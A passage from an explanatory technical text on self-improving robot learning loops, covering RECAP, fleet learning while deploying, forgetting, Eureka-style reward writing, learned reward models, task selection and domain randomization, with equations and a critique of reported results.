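3. A formula compares the robot's progress after each action with that prediction, and labels the action positive or negative.
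4. The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, with the labels as an extra input.

The reward behind the value model is simple. Each step costs 1, a successful ending adds nothing, and a failed ending brings a large penalty. The total reward from any moment to a successful end is therefore minus the number of steps left. If $V(o_t)$ is the value model's prediction of that total from the observation $o_t$, the advantage of the action at step $t$ is

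$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, and $N$ is 50 during practice on a task. In an invented example, the value model predicts 600 remaining steps when the robot picks up a sleeve. Fifty steps later it predicts 520, so the advantage is $-50 - 520 + 600 = 30$, meaning the robot is 30 steps ahead of the original prediction. If the sleeve had slipped and the prediction had risen to 650, the advantage would have been $-100$. The real system rescales the values so that long and short tasks are comparable.

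An action gets the positive label if its advantage is above a threshold. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from each round's attempts was positive. For T-shirts and shorts they allowed only about 10%, because the policy already succeeded often but worked slowly, and a stricter threshold favours fast movements.

The training objective for the policy is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I_t, o_t, \ell)\right]$$

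Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $a_t$ for the recorded action, $\ell$ for the written instruction and $I_t$ for the label. The first term trains the policy to reproduce the action without the label, and the second trains it to do so with the label. The balance between them is set by $\alpha$. In practice, the researchers got a similar effect by leaving out the label 30% of the time.

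While the robot is working, the software normally supplies the positive label, so the policy produces the kind of action that had that label in training. Bad actions teach the network which movements belong with the negative label. An older method, advantage-weighted regression, instead gives bad actions little or no weight. A policy trained with it on the same T-shirt and shorts data reached a reasonable success rate but completed far fewer items per hour than one trained with RECAP.

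The expert's corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value model predicts. This assumes that the expert is always right, which Amin and colleagues acknowledge is a weak assumption. Taking over in the middle of a task is disruptive, the quality of the corrections varies, and a person cannot easily correct subtle qualities such as overall speed. The corrections mostly fix large mistakes, and the robot's own attempts improve the details.

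#### Results on real robots

The main measure was throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, which reflects both speed and reliability. Amin and colleagues compared the final policy with one given the same kind of pretraining and task demonstrations but no practice on the robot. Practice more than doubled throughput for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final policy succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry, where the test item was a button-up shirt, one of the hardest things to fold. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

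The T-shirts and shorts task gives the best evidence that practice alone can help. Four robots collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and throughput rose by 50% overall. People labelled the outcomes, but no expert corrected the robots' movements. Most of the gain in success came in the first round, which raised the rate above 90%. The second round mainly made the robots faster.

Box assembly was harder. Each round used 600 autonomous attempts and another 360 with corrections. Throughput fell after the first round, then rose to twice its starting level after the second. After only one round, the method would have appeared to make box assembly slower.

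In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text of the 2025 paper credits this to reinforcement learning without corrections, but an appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections in the data for the same test. Until the researchers resolve this discrepancy, the results on T-shirts and shorts are better evidence for learning without corrections.

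#### What carries over between rounds

RECAP restarts both the policy and the value model from pretrained weights in each round, so only the recordings carry over. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) specify in the conference version of *π\*0.6* that each task's specialist trains separately from the same pretrained policy.

Amin and colleagues found that restarting helped avoid drift, in which small unwanted changes build up over several rounds. Restarting should also make a bad round easier to undo, since engineers could remove that round's recordings and train again.

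People did much of the work around each update. Expert operators gave the corrections, human raters judged success, and people reset the scene, while the value model labelled individual actions. The researchers do not describe any check that a new version had to pass before deployment, or say who approved the policies for the home or for the factory where the robot assembled boxes.

### Using predicted steps to score practice

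RECAP needs a person to label every attempt. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* replaces most of those labels with the policy's own estimate of how many steps remain. If $d(o,g)$ is the expected number of steps from observation $o$ to goal $g$, the reward for an action is

$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g)$$

An action that reduces the estimate from 40 steps to 37 earns 3. If the robot then drops a peg and the estimate jumps to 60, it loses 23. The same estimate detects success:

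$$\text{success}(o,g) = 1 \quad \text{if } d(o,g) \le s, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The threshold $s$ is a very small number of steps. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* reports that using this threshold worked much more reliably than training the network to answer a separate yes-or-no question about success.

Practice starts with two copies of the trained network. One controls the robot and changes during practice, while the other stays frozen, calculates rewards and detects success. If the scoring copy changed too, the robot's score could rise only because that copy had started giving higher scores for the same performance. Freezing it prevents this but also preserves any mistakes it learned from the demonstrations.

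The robot tries to carry out an instruction until the success detector stops it, the time runs out or a human operator ends the attempt. The training algorithm then makes each action more or less likely according to the rewards that followed it, with later rewards counting for less. After a set number of updates, the algorithm deletes the batch of attempts, and the robot collects a new one with the updated policy. The weights carry over to the next batch but the practice data does not, which is the opposite of RECAP.

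A small simulation shows how practice can improve on demonstrations. The researchers programmed a moving point to visit five unnecessary places before going to its goal, and a policy that copied these demonstrations made similar detours. Because every detour delayed reaching the goal, training on the estimated number of steps favored shorter routes, and practice quickly brought the policy close to the best one.

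The researchers tested two systems, both in simulation and in the real world: LanguageTable, in which an arm pushes objects around a table, and Aloha, which has two arms and does tasks such as inserting a peg into a socket. On LanguageTable, practice that added 10% to the robot time raised the success rate from 45% to 75%, while collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. It is unclear from the paper's summary whether this comparison used real or simulated robots, so the 30-point gain may not apply to real robots.

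The researchers also report that robots learned new behaviours well outside the demonstrations, and that large-scale pretraining was important to the method's efficiency.

One operator could watch several robots and end an attempt, for example when a robot got into a bad position, but did not correct their movements. The frozen network labelled progress and success, and the training loop passed the new weights straight to the next round of practice. Weights released for further training have to meet a much lower standard than weights released to a customer.

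### Learning While Deploying

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy across a fleet of 16 two-armed robots from the Chinese company AGIBOT. Four robots restocked groceries, and three worked on each of four longer tasks: making tea, juice and cocktails, and packing shoes. Online training lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of data.

Before that, the policy had started as $\pi_{0.5}$, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, and learned to copy 336.6 hours of demonstrations. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on 652.5 hours of data, which also included old attempts and recordings in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. About a third of this data consisted of failures.

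The fleet's update has two parts. First, a critic estimates how likely an action is to lead to success. The reward is 1 if the whole task succeeds and 0 otherwise, so the critic has to work out which earlier actions deserve credit. Its training target for a short sequence of $H$ actions is

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma^H\, \text{Quant}_\tau\big(V(s_{t+H})\big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward during the sequence, and $\gamma$ makes later success count slightly less. $V(s_{t+H})$ is the range of values that the critic gives to recorded actions in the situation the robot reaches next. $\text{Quant}_\tau$ picks a point in that range. With $\tau = 0.9$, for example, at least 90% of the range is at or below that point. A high $\tau$ gives credit to good actions that are rare in the recordings and that an average would hide. When the range is wide and the critic's estimates are uncertain, the system lowers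 $\tau$ to avoid overestimating the value.

Such a target can connect parts of different attempts. Suppose one robot prepares tea well but spills it at the end, while another starts badly, recovers and pours correctly. The critic can learn that the first robot's preparation leads to a situation from which success is possible, even though that attempt failed.

The second part moves the policy toward actions that the critic rates highly while keeping it close to the policy that copied demonstrations:

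$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the original imitation policy, $Q(s,a)$ is the critic's rating of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the rating counts. The update changes the policy's weights, unlike Q-Planning, which uses the critic only to choose among actions proposed by a frozen policy.

The table compares the policy that only copied demonstrations with the one after reinforcement learning on stored data and the one after the fleet's practice:

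| Task | Demonstrations only | After stored data | After fleet practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf restocking | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correcting misplaced items | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Freezer restocking | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Open-cooler restocking | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Tea | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Fruit juice | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Cocktail | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Packing shoes | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
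| Average | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Freezer restocking rose from 92% to 97% with online practice, a small difference that would need many trials to confirm. Another version of the method, with a simpler value estimate, scored 100% on the same task before online practice and 92% after it. Because closely related versions vary this much, the freezer result alone is weak evidence of a gain from online practice.

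The longer tasks support the method better, because scores on all four rose by 6 to 17 points. Human evaluators gave each step 1 for a clean success, 0.5 for a minor flaw or a single retry, and 0 for failure, then averaged the steps. In a hypothetical six-step task, a robot that did the first five steps perfectly but always failed the last would score 0.83 without ever finishing. So the average of 0.95 does not mean that the robots completed 95% of all tasks, although the paper's abstract calls it a success rate.

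The first improvement, from 0.76 to 0.88, came before the fleet practised. The better use of failures and the extra recordings probably both contributed, since the imitation policy had seen only demonstrations. Wang and colleagues also adapted RECAP to train one policy for all eight tasks, which averaged 0.85. This comparison is useful, but it does not test RECAP as Physical Intelligence used it, with a separate policy for each task.

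Human operators took over whenever they judged that a robot needed correction. The system stored their actions alongside the robot's and gave both the same final success or failure label, whereas RECAP always labels corrections positive. Wang and colleagues do not specify who or what assigned the success or failure labels during training.

The central computer released new weights to the robots automatically every 50 training steps. In a profiled eight-hour run, the robots typically received them 38 seconds after release. The procedure includes no test of new weights before their release, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety. Automatic release may be reasonable in a supervised experiment, but a faulty update could quickly reach every robot.

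AGIBOT tested *Learning while Deploying* (2026) on a fixed set of tasks, with people ready to intervene. The experiment was only a small step toward what the method's name suggests, robots that learn while serving customers. The company's announcement begins with an example of such a robot adapting to the height of a kitchen counter in someone's home.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes training with up to 96 robots and no additional expert corrections of their actions. The researchers kept the collection time per robot fixed, so larger fleets also produced more total data. Better results with more robots could therefore come from more experience, more varied experience or both.

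### Forgetting

Weight updates can damage old skills because a network uses many of the same weights for different tasks. Training on a new task reduces errors on that task without accounting for old ones, unless it includes something to protect them.

Training a policy on a new task can make it worse at an old one. Suppose the policy has a single weight $w$, with an error of $(w-1)^2$ on the old task and $(w-3)^2$ on the new one. The old policy has $w=1$, so its error on the old task is 0. Training only on the new task moves $w$ to 3 and raises the old task's error to 4. A real network has millions or billions of weights, so training can often find values that suit both tasks, but only if the training method favors them.

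In 2026 results for Krishnan's grasping robot, success on the demonstrated hard cases fell from 37.3% to 21.2% in the fresh reinforcement-learning run. Those cases were unusually difficult, so the drop probably overstates the damage to old skills in general.

Replay, a common protection against forgetting, mixes old recordings into the new training data, so that losing an old skill raises the training error. With equal amounts of old and new data in the example above, the best weight is 2, and both errors are 1. Replay is simple, but someone has to store suitable old data and decide how much of it to use.

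Another protection adds a penalty for changing weights that were important to earlier tasks:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task, $\theta_i$ is one of the weights, and $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is its value before the new training. $F_i$ estimates how much the old tasks depend on that weight, and $\lambda$ here sets the overall strength of the penalty. Training can freely change weights with a small $F_i$ but keeps those with a large $F_i$ near their old values. This method avoids storing the old recordings, but a poor estimate of importance can protect the wrong weights, and a strong penalty can prevent the robot from learning the new task.

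Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting is for VLAs. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports severe forgetting when a policy trains on one set of real-robot demonstrations after another. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) makes a more optimistic claim in its title. Training details may explain some of the difference, because the first paper finds that stability depends heavily on replay settings and on scaling the robot's actions consistently. If an output of 0.5 means a movement of 5 cm in the old data and 10 cm in the new data, the robot can fail an old task even when the network's output is unchanged.

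RECAP's separate specialists avoid part of the problem. Training on espresso cannot damage the box-folding policy, because the two have different weights after pretraining. The drawbacks are that each task needs its own policy and that an espresso specialist may still lose other skills the pretrained policy had. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* deletes its practice data after each batch, so it cannot replay earlier practice. But its reward favours situations that the demonstrators handled well, which helps keep the policy near familiar behaviour.

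Wang and colleagues tried to protect the policy's existing skills in two ways. During online practice, they drew about half of each training batch from the older store of data. They also froze the large part of the policy that processes images and language, and updated only the smaller part that generates movements. Performance did not drop on any of the eight tasks during the fleet's practice. But the robots were still practising all eight, so the test could not show whether the policy had lost skills that the fleet no longer used.

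## Loops that change the reward

RECAP and the AGIBOT fleet changed a policy's weights while the goal of training stayed the same. Changing the reward changes that goal but not the weights, so the robot behaves exactly as before until the next training run.

Invented scores for Krishnan's grasping robot illustrate this. Grip A lifts an object the full 5 cm, for a lift term of 1, with finger coverage of 0.2. Grip B lifts it only 4 cm, for a lift term of 0.8, with coverage of 0.8. If the other terms are equal, the original weight of 0.3 on coverage gives A 1.06 points and B 1.04. Raising the weight to 0.5 gives A 1.10 and B 1.20, so training would favour B even though it fails the 5 cm test.

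The reward is part of the improver. Han and colleagues count a system's rewrite of its reward code as a process revision if the system keeps the new version and trains the next policy with it, even if the program that writes the code stays the same.

### Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had the language model GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots. One round has five steps:

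1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists what a reward can refer to, such as fingertip positions. It writes 16 reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a separate policy with each working function.
3. A fixed formula, called the fitness function, scores each policy on the task itself.
4. A script turns the best policy's training record into text, with the fitness and the value of each reward term at intervals during training.
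5. GPT-4 reads this text alongside the best reward function and writes 16 new ones.

The search runs for five rounds and starts afresh five times, so it can try 400 reward functions per task. In symbols, it looks for the reward $R$ that maximises

$$F(A_M(R))$$

where $A_M(R)$ is the policy that results from training with $R$ in the simulated world $M$, and $F$ is the fitness function.

The text feedback helps GPT-4 find the faulty term. If a term's value hardly changes during training, for example, the instructions suggest rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. In one reward function for turning an object in a robot hand, GPT-4 replaced a term that grew as the fingertips moved away from the object with one that grew as they moved closer. It also added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. When GPT-4 received only the fitness scores, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

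Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with rewards written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, which the paper's abstract describes as outperforming human experts. The average improvement was 52%, with each task's score capped to keep a few huge gains from dominating. The training settings suited the human rewards, which makes the result more impressive. But Eureka chose its best reward function using the same measure as the final comparison.

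People set the prompts, the number of candidates, the training algorithm and the fitness function, and this outer procedure never changed. GPT-4's weights also stayed the same.

A fixed fitness function can still measure a task poorly. One task was to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but its fitness function checked only whether the spout was within 0.05 simulator length units of the bucket. A policy could get the maximum score without pouring anything, and GPT-4 could not correct the formula.

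The fitness function for a running humanoid measured only forward progress, not how the robot ran. Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments on the robot's movement. The new policy ran a little more slowly, but a large majority of 20 students from outside the project preferred its gait.

These tests all took place in simulation, so they don't show whether the policies would work on hardware. A follow-up, DrEureka, tested policies on physical robots.

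### Reward models that watch the robot

For real robots, researchers often train a reward model, a network that scores an attempt from camera images and the written instruction.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model that scores a video of a whole attempt from 1, for no success, to 5, for perfect completion. Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers made failures out of them by cutting some videos short and pairing others with the wrong instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure when paired with the instruction to clean the pot. Without these examples, the average error of a smaller version of the model rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points.

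The full-size RoboReward model was off by 0.665 points on average across 2,831 test examples whose scores a person had checked. OpenAI's GPT-5 was off by 0.811, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, by 0.906. Both date from 2025, and newer models may do better. The RoboReward model's error also varied widely, and averaged 1.394 points on recordings from one two-armed robot.

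An average error doesn't show which mistakes matter. On this scale, a 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement. Mistaking a 4 for a 5 is an error of only one point, but it can cause a failure to be recorded as a success.

Lee and colleagues then used three sources of reward to train a real robot arm, and tested each resulting policy 20 times per task:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
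|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With 20 trials, the gap between 75% and 50% is only five successes, so it could be partly luck. The much weaker result with Gemini on the monkey task is harder to explain as luck. Human labeling also took fairly little work at this scale. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person had to label at least 86 attempts per run.

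*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to estimate progress throughout an attempt, using several cameras. One human demonstration adapts the model to a new task, and it then stays fixed while the policy trains. In a test before any reinforcement learning, it correctly classified the outcomes of 92.8% of 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk, compared with 83.9% for GPT-5. With only one camera view, the reward model also scored 83.9%. General-purpose models often mistook near-misses for successes.

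Even accurate progress estimates can make a bad reward. Suppose a robot is 90% of the way through a task and receives only the change in estimated progress. If a final push has an even chance of finishing the task or dropping it back to 50% with no recovery, the expected reward is

$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times (-0.4) = -0.15$$

Standing still earns 0, so training would favour a robot that never finishes. Tan and colleagues avoid this by using

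$$r_t = r_{\text{gold}} + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Here $\Phi(s_t)$ is the estimated progress at step $t$, $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less, and $r_{\text{gold}}$ is 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. The discounted sum of the progress terms is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting position. These terms help the robot learn along the way but cannot make stopping early better than finishing. On three real tasks, removing this correction cut the success rate from 85.0% to 41.3%.

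To avoid continuous human monitoring, Tan and colleagues set $r_{\text{gold}}$ to 1 whenever the reward model's estimate reaches 0.95. This is an important limit on the proof, because the formula then protects the robot from stalling but not from a reward model that scores an unfinished task as complete.

### Retraining the reward model with the policy

As a policy changes, it may produce behaviour that was absent from a fixed reward model's training data. The frozen progress rewards that kept a policy from inflating its own score also have this drawback. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead retrains its reward model, eVTA0, on the policy's latest attempts.

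The model estimates the probability that an attempt will succeed. Its training target at step $t$ is

$$y_t = \begin{cases} z & \text{at the end of the attempt} \\ \bar{p}_{t+1} & \text{before the end} \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the final label, normally 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\bar{p}_{t+1}$ is the estimate that a slowly updated copy of the model makes with one more observation. Training moves the last estimate toward the true outcome and each earlier estimate toward the one that follows it. The policy's reward is the estimated probability minus 1, so a state with an estimated 80% chance of success gives a reward of −0.2 per step. This keeps a robot from gaining reward just by taking longer.

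In a test on 400 simulated attempts, eVTA0's final estimates had a mean squared error of 0.06. The next best model was Robometer, a reward model with extra training for the same benchmark, which had an error of 0.10. However, eVTA0 had an advantage because its training attempts came from the same policy as the test attempts.

Wu and colleagues also tried the full loop on a real arm, which had to move a carrot from a conveyor belt to a plate and stack one shuttlecock on another. The robot made 50 attempts, which trained first the reward model and then the policy. The new policy made another 50 attempts, and both were trained again. For comparison, the researchers trained a reward model once on the same 100 attempts and kept it fixed while training the policy:

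| Successes out of 50 | Carrot | Shuttlecock |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 32 | 30 |
| Fixed reward model | 36 | 39 |
| Retrained reward model | 42 | 43 |

The retrained version did better on both tasks, but by only six successes on one and four on the other, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Both reward models saw all 100 attempts, so the comparison tests the effect of training in two stages and doesn't show what happens when a reward model falls behind the policy.

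The success labels keep this loop tied to the real task. If eVTA0 produced its own labels, an early mistake could become training data and grow stronger with each round. Wu and colleagues do not specify who or what labelled the attempts on the real arm, which is an important omission.

### A part that only looks inserted

A reward model can misjudge a task such as insertion. Tan and colleagues show a real insertion attempt in which VLAC, an older camera-based model, followed the human-annotated reward less closely than their own model did. The numbers below are invented to show how such an error could affect training.

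A robot must push a peg 20 mm into a hole. From the camera's position, a peg that is lined up but only 2 mm deep looks almost the same as one fully inserted. The reward model accepts 95% of full insertions and 80% of these shallow ones, and rejects every other failure.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inserted | 70% | 0% |
| Aligned but shallow | 2% | 100% |
| Other failures | 28% | 0% |
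| Accepted by the reward model | 68% | 80% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 95% | 20% |

The reward model mistakenly rewards shallow pegs, but it looks excellent at first because they are rare. Lining up a peg is easier than pushing it in and earns more reward on average, so training makes shallow pegs common. The score rises from 68% to 80% while the robot loses the ability to insert the peg.

A depth reading would show the problem immediately, since the gripper would stop 18 mm too high. A force reading can help only together with the depth, because a peg meets resistance both when it jams near the top and when it reaches the bottom.

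Retraining the reward model would fix this only if the new labels came from something better than the same camera view. Otherwise, each round would add more shallow pegs labelled as successes. Even correct labels could have less effect in eVTA0, because Wu and colleagues give failed attempts partial credit when they resemble successful ones. This is sensible when a robot runs out of time just before finishing, but a shallow peg also closely resembles a success.

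### A success measure outside the loop

The remedy is a success measure that the loop cannot edit. For the peg, people could set a minimum depth and store that rule where neither the training code nor the reward model can change it. This matters more when AI agents write the success checks themselves, as in ENPIRE.

Keeping one test out of training also helps. Once the depth reading affects the reward, the policy may learn to get good readings without doing the task, for example by pushing the gripper down while the peg slips through its fingers. A person could inspect a sample of finished parts, or a machine could pull on them, without using the results as rewards. Han and colleagues likewise propose testing frozen candidates on hidden outcomes that don't feed back into the updates being assessed.

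People wrote the success criterion in all four systems, though they left different parts of the judging to software:

| System | Success criterion | Judge during training | Final test on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Formula from the task's designers | Simulator | None |
| RoboReward | Written five-point scale | Reward model | 20 trials per task |
| Robo-Dopamine | A demonstration and a 0.95 threshold | Reward model | Eight real tasks |
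| eVTA0 | Success or failure at the end | Reward model, trained on outcome labels | 50 trials per task |

The research teams ran the hardware trials as experiments, and did not present them as approval for everyday use.

An outside measure brings back some of the work that an automatic reward was meant to avoid. Sensors need fitting and calibrating, a pull test adds time to each attempt, and a person who labels 86 attempts for one task may not be able to do the same for a fleet. A fixed measure can also be wrong, as in the kettle example. Someone then has to correct it and retest the older policies, because scores from the old and new measures aren't comparable.

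## Loops that change the practice tasks and the simulator

Even with a sound success measure, a robot learns little from tasks it has already mastered or from a simulator that behaves unlike the real world. Some loops can therefore change which task comes next, the simulator's physical settings, or a learned world model that replaces the simulator. The rule for making these choices may stay the same even if the choices differ every round, so a robot that practises with drawers today and mugs tomorrow may be following a single formula.

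### Choosing the next task

POET, a program from 2019, generated its own practice tasks. It trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses, with a separate controller for each course. It periodically made new courses by randomly altering old ones, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump. It kept a new course only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the existing controllers, and it preferred courses unlike those it already had. It also tested controllers on each other's courses and replaced a course's controller when another did better there, so skills learned on one course could help on another.

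Han and colleagues use POET as their example of open-ended learning, which changes the problems a system meets as it learns. People chose POET's kinds of obstacles, its difficulty limits and its way of altering courses, and these stayed fixed. POET also worked only in simulation, where a program can create any course it needs, while a real robot can practise only what the objects in front of it allow.

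FIND works within that restriction. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, put a Franka arm at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. They gave it eight tasks in four pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing the drawer. One round goes like this:

1. A model that reads images and text looks at the table and works out which of the eight tasks are possible.
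2. A formula gives the possible tasks with low recent success a higher chance of selection.
3. The arm attempts the selected task.
4. The model compares pictures from before and after the attempt and records a success or a failure.
5. The result updates the task's record and helps train the policy. The next round starts with the objects wherever they ended up.

If $\hat p_i$ is the success rate on task $i$ over its last 20 attempts, the task's weight and its chance of selection are

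$$w_i = \max(\epsilon,\, 1-\hat p_i), \qquad P(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \text{ possible}} w_j}$$

The small number $\epsilon$ keeps mastered tasks in the rotation, so that the system can detect if the robot gets worse at them. For example, if three tasks are possible and their recent success rates are 95%, 60% and 40%, their weights are 0.05, 0.4 and 0.6, and their chances of selection are about 5%, 38% and 57%.

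A task that the robot always fails would get the highest weight, and the formula, unlike POET, has no upper limit on difficulty. Fang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the policy can already do each task some of the time. Their policy had trained on 50 demonstrations per task and started with an average success rate of 55%.

Practice raised that average to 71.9% across five separate training runs, with people judging 20 attempts per task at the end of each. Improvement was much weaker without the formula for choosing tasks, so the choice of practice seems to have mattered. The VLA stayed frozen. The gain came from a small second network that adds limited corrections to the VLA's movements, and from a critic that allows a correction only if it predicts a benefit. Both stay on during the test, unlike FIND, the removable helper described earlier.

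Any system like this needs separate tests with a fixed mix of tasks, because the practice score can be misleading. Suppose a robot succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. If it practises both equally, its practice score is 65%. Later it succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, but hard tasks now make up 90% of its practice. Its practice score falls to 54.5%, even though it has improved at both kinds of task.

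The arm also needed people less often than most robots that practise. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, someone had to rearrange the scene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average, usually because an object had landed in an awkward position. The longest stretch without help lasted 48 minutes. The arm needed little help in large part because the tasks are paired, so closing a drawer sets up the next attempt at opening it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not extend to tasks whose end state doesn't lead to anything useful. The researchers chose the eight tasks, the formula and the rules for when each task is possible, and none of these changed during practice.

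### RoboCoach

FIND discovers weaknesses from the real arm's failures, while *RoboCoach* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for them in imagined attempts, then asks people to demonstrate the weak skills. *RoboCoach* divides long tasks into skills such as picking, pressing and pulling. Each skill has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen VLA.

The policy attempts each task inside a world model, which generates video of what would happen after each movement. Another model uses the video to determine when each step is complete. If a step runs out of time, the attempt ends and that step is recorded as the failure. The system runs each attempt three times and counts the result only if at least two runs end the same way. It then ranks the steps by how often they failed, giving every task equal weight. People record 25 demonstrations on real robots for each of the top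 two steps, and training updates only the adapters for those skills.

Blaming each failed attempt on its first error can hide later errors. If a robot drops the bread in 90% of its attempts, at most 10% can reveal a problem with putting the lid on the pan. That is a good reason to repeat the process, and Liu and colleagues ran three rounds.

On a Franka arm, the demonstrations improved the skills they covered. The first round of demonstrations covered pulling a lamp cord and placing a lid. Success rose from 15% to 70% on the lamp task and from 10% to 55% on the bread-and-pan task, but stayed at 15% on a third task, pressing two buttons. The second round included pressing one of the buttons, and success on the two-button task rose to 65%.

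The third round brought average success to the 75.0% mentioned earlier, against 30.0% with evenly spread demonstrations. However, this comparison changed two things at once, because the evenly spread demonstrations trained a single adapter shared by all skills. The 45-point gap is therefore weaker evidence for choosing demonstrations well than it first appears. Liu and colleagues separated the two effects on a pair of simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboTwin:

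| Demonstrations | Adapters | LIBERO (%) | RoboTwin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | Starting policy | 66.0 | 58.8 |
| Spread evenly | One shared | 67.0 | 59.6 |
| Chosen with the world model | One shared | 67.8 | 54.8 |
| Random skills | One per skill | 68.4 | 55.2 |
| Chosen with the world model | One per skill | 71.2 | 68.0 |

The chosen demonstrations helped only when each skill had its own adapter. With a shared adapter, they made almost no difference on LIBERO and did worse than evenly spread ones on RoboTwin. The differences on LIBERO are small enough to be partly luck, since each score comes from 500 attempts, but the 12.8-point advantage over random skills on RoboTwin is more convincing.

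The separate adapters also let the real robots recombine skills. On four sequences of steps held out of training, RoboCoach succeeded in 35% of attempts on average, while the policy with the shared adapter never succeeded. RoboCoach's success rate ranged from 65% for a longer table-setting task to 15% for pressing a button and then pulling the lamp cord.

RoboCoach changes its requests from round to round, but the world model, time limits and ranking formula it uses to produce them stay fixed during coaching. People also defined the list of skills in advance, so the system cannot discover that a task needs a new skill.

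### Changing the simulator's physical settings

Every object in the simulator for Krishnan's grasping robot has the same friction. A policy trained there may depend on that exact value and drop a real object that is more slippery. A common remedy, domain randomization, varies settings such as friction from one attempt to the next, but someone still has to choose the ranges. A range that is too narrow may exclude the real value, and the policy may learn nothing if the range is too wide from the start.

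Automatic domain randomization, which OpenAI used in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, widens the ranges as the policy improves. It begins with almost no variation and regularly tests the policy with one setting at the edge of its range. If $h$ is the upper edge and $p$ is the policy's performance there, the update is

$$h \leftarrow \begin{cases} h+\Delta & \text{if } p \ge t_{\text{high}} \\ h-\Delta & \text{if } p \le t_{\text{low}} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

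Here $\Delta$ is the step size, and $t_{\text{high}}$ and $t_{\text{low}}$ are thresholds. The lower edge follows the same rule in the opposite direction.

In an invented example, friction varies from 0.9 to 1.1, the range's edges move in steps of 0.05, and the thresholds are 80% and 50%. The policy succeeds in 83 of 100 attempts at a friction of 1.1, so the upper edge moves to 1.15. At 0.9 it succeeds in only 46, so the lower edge moves in to 0.95. If the policy then scores 65% at 1.15, the upper edge stays there until further training raises the score.

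The range shows which simulated conditions the policy can handle, but real conditions may fall outside it. If the real friction is 0.6 and the range goes no lower than 0.8, the policy has never practised with anything so slippery. The procedure cannot detect this because it takes no measurements from the real robot. It also varies only the settings the engineers listed. The engineers choose the thresholds and the step size too, so the ranges change under a fixed rule.

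DrEureka, a 2024 follow-up to Eureka, has a language model propose the ranges for the simulator's physical settings. The model first writes a reward function, following instructions to encourage safe movement, and reinforcement learning uses it to train an initial policy. A program then changes one physical setting at a time to find the values at which this policy still works. The language model uses those limits to propose a range for each setting, and reinforcement learning trains a new policy with the proposed ranges.

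A language model can use general knowledge that a threshold rule lacks. For example, it might give gravity a narrower range than floor friction, because gravity hardly differs from room to room. DrEureka changes both the reward and the simulator's settings, but researchers designed the sequence of steps and the prompts. Its hardware tests included a robot dog that balanced on a yoga ball.

### Rebuilding real failures

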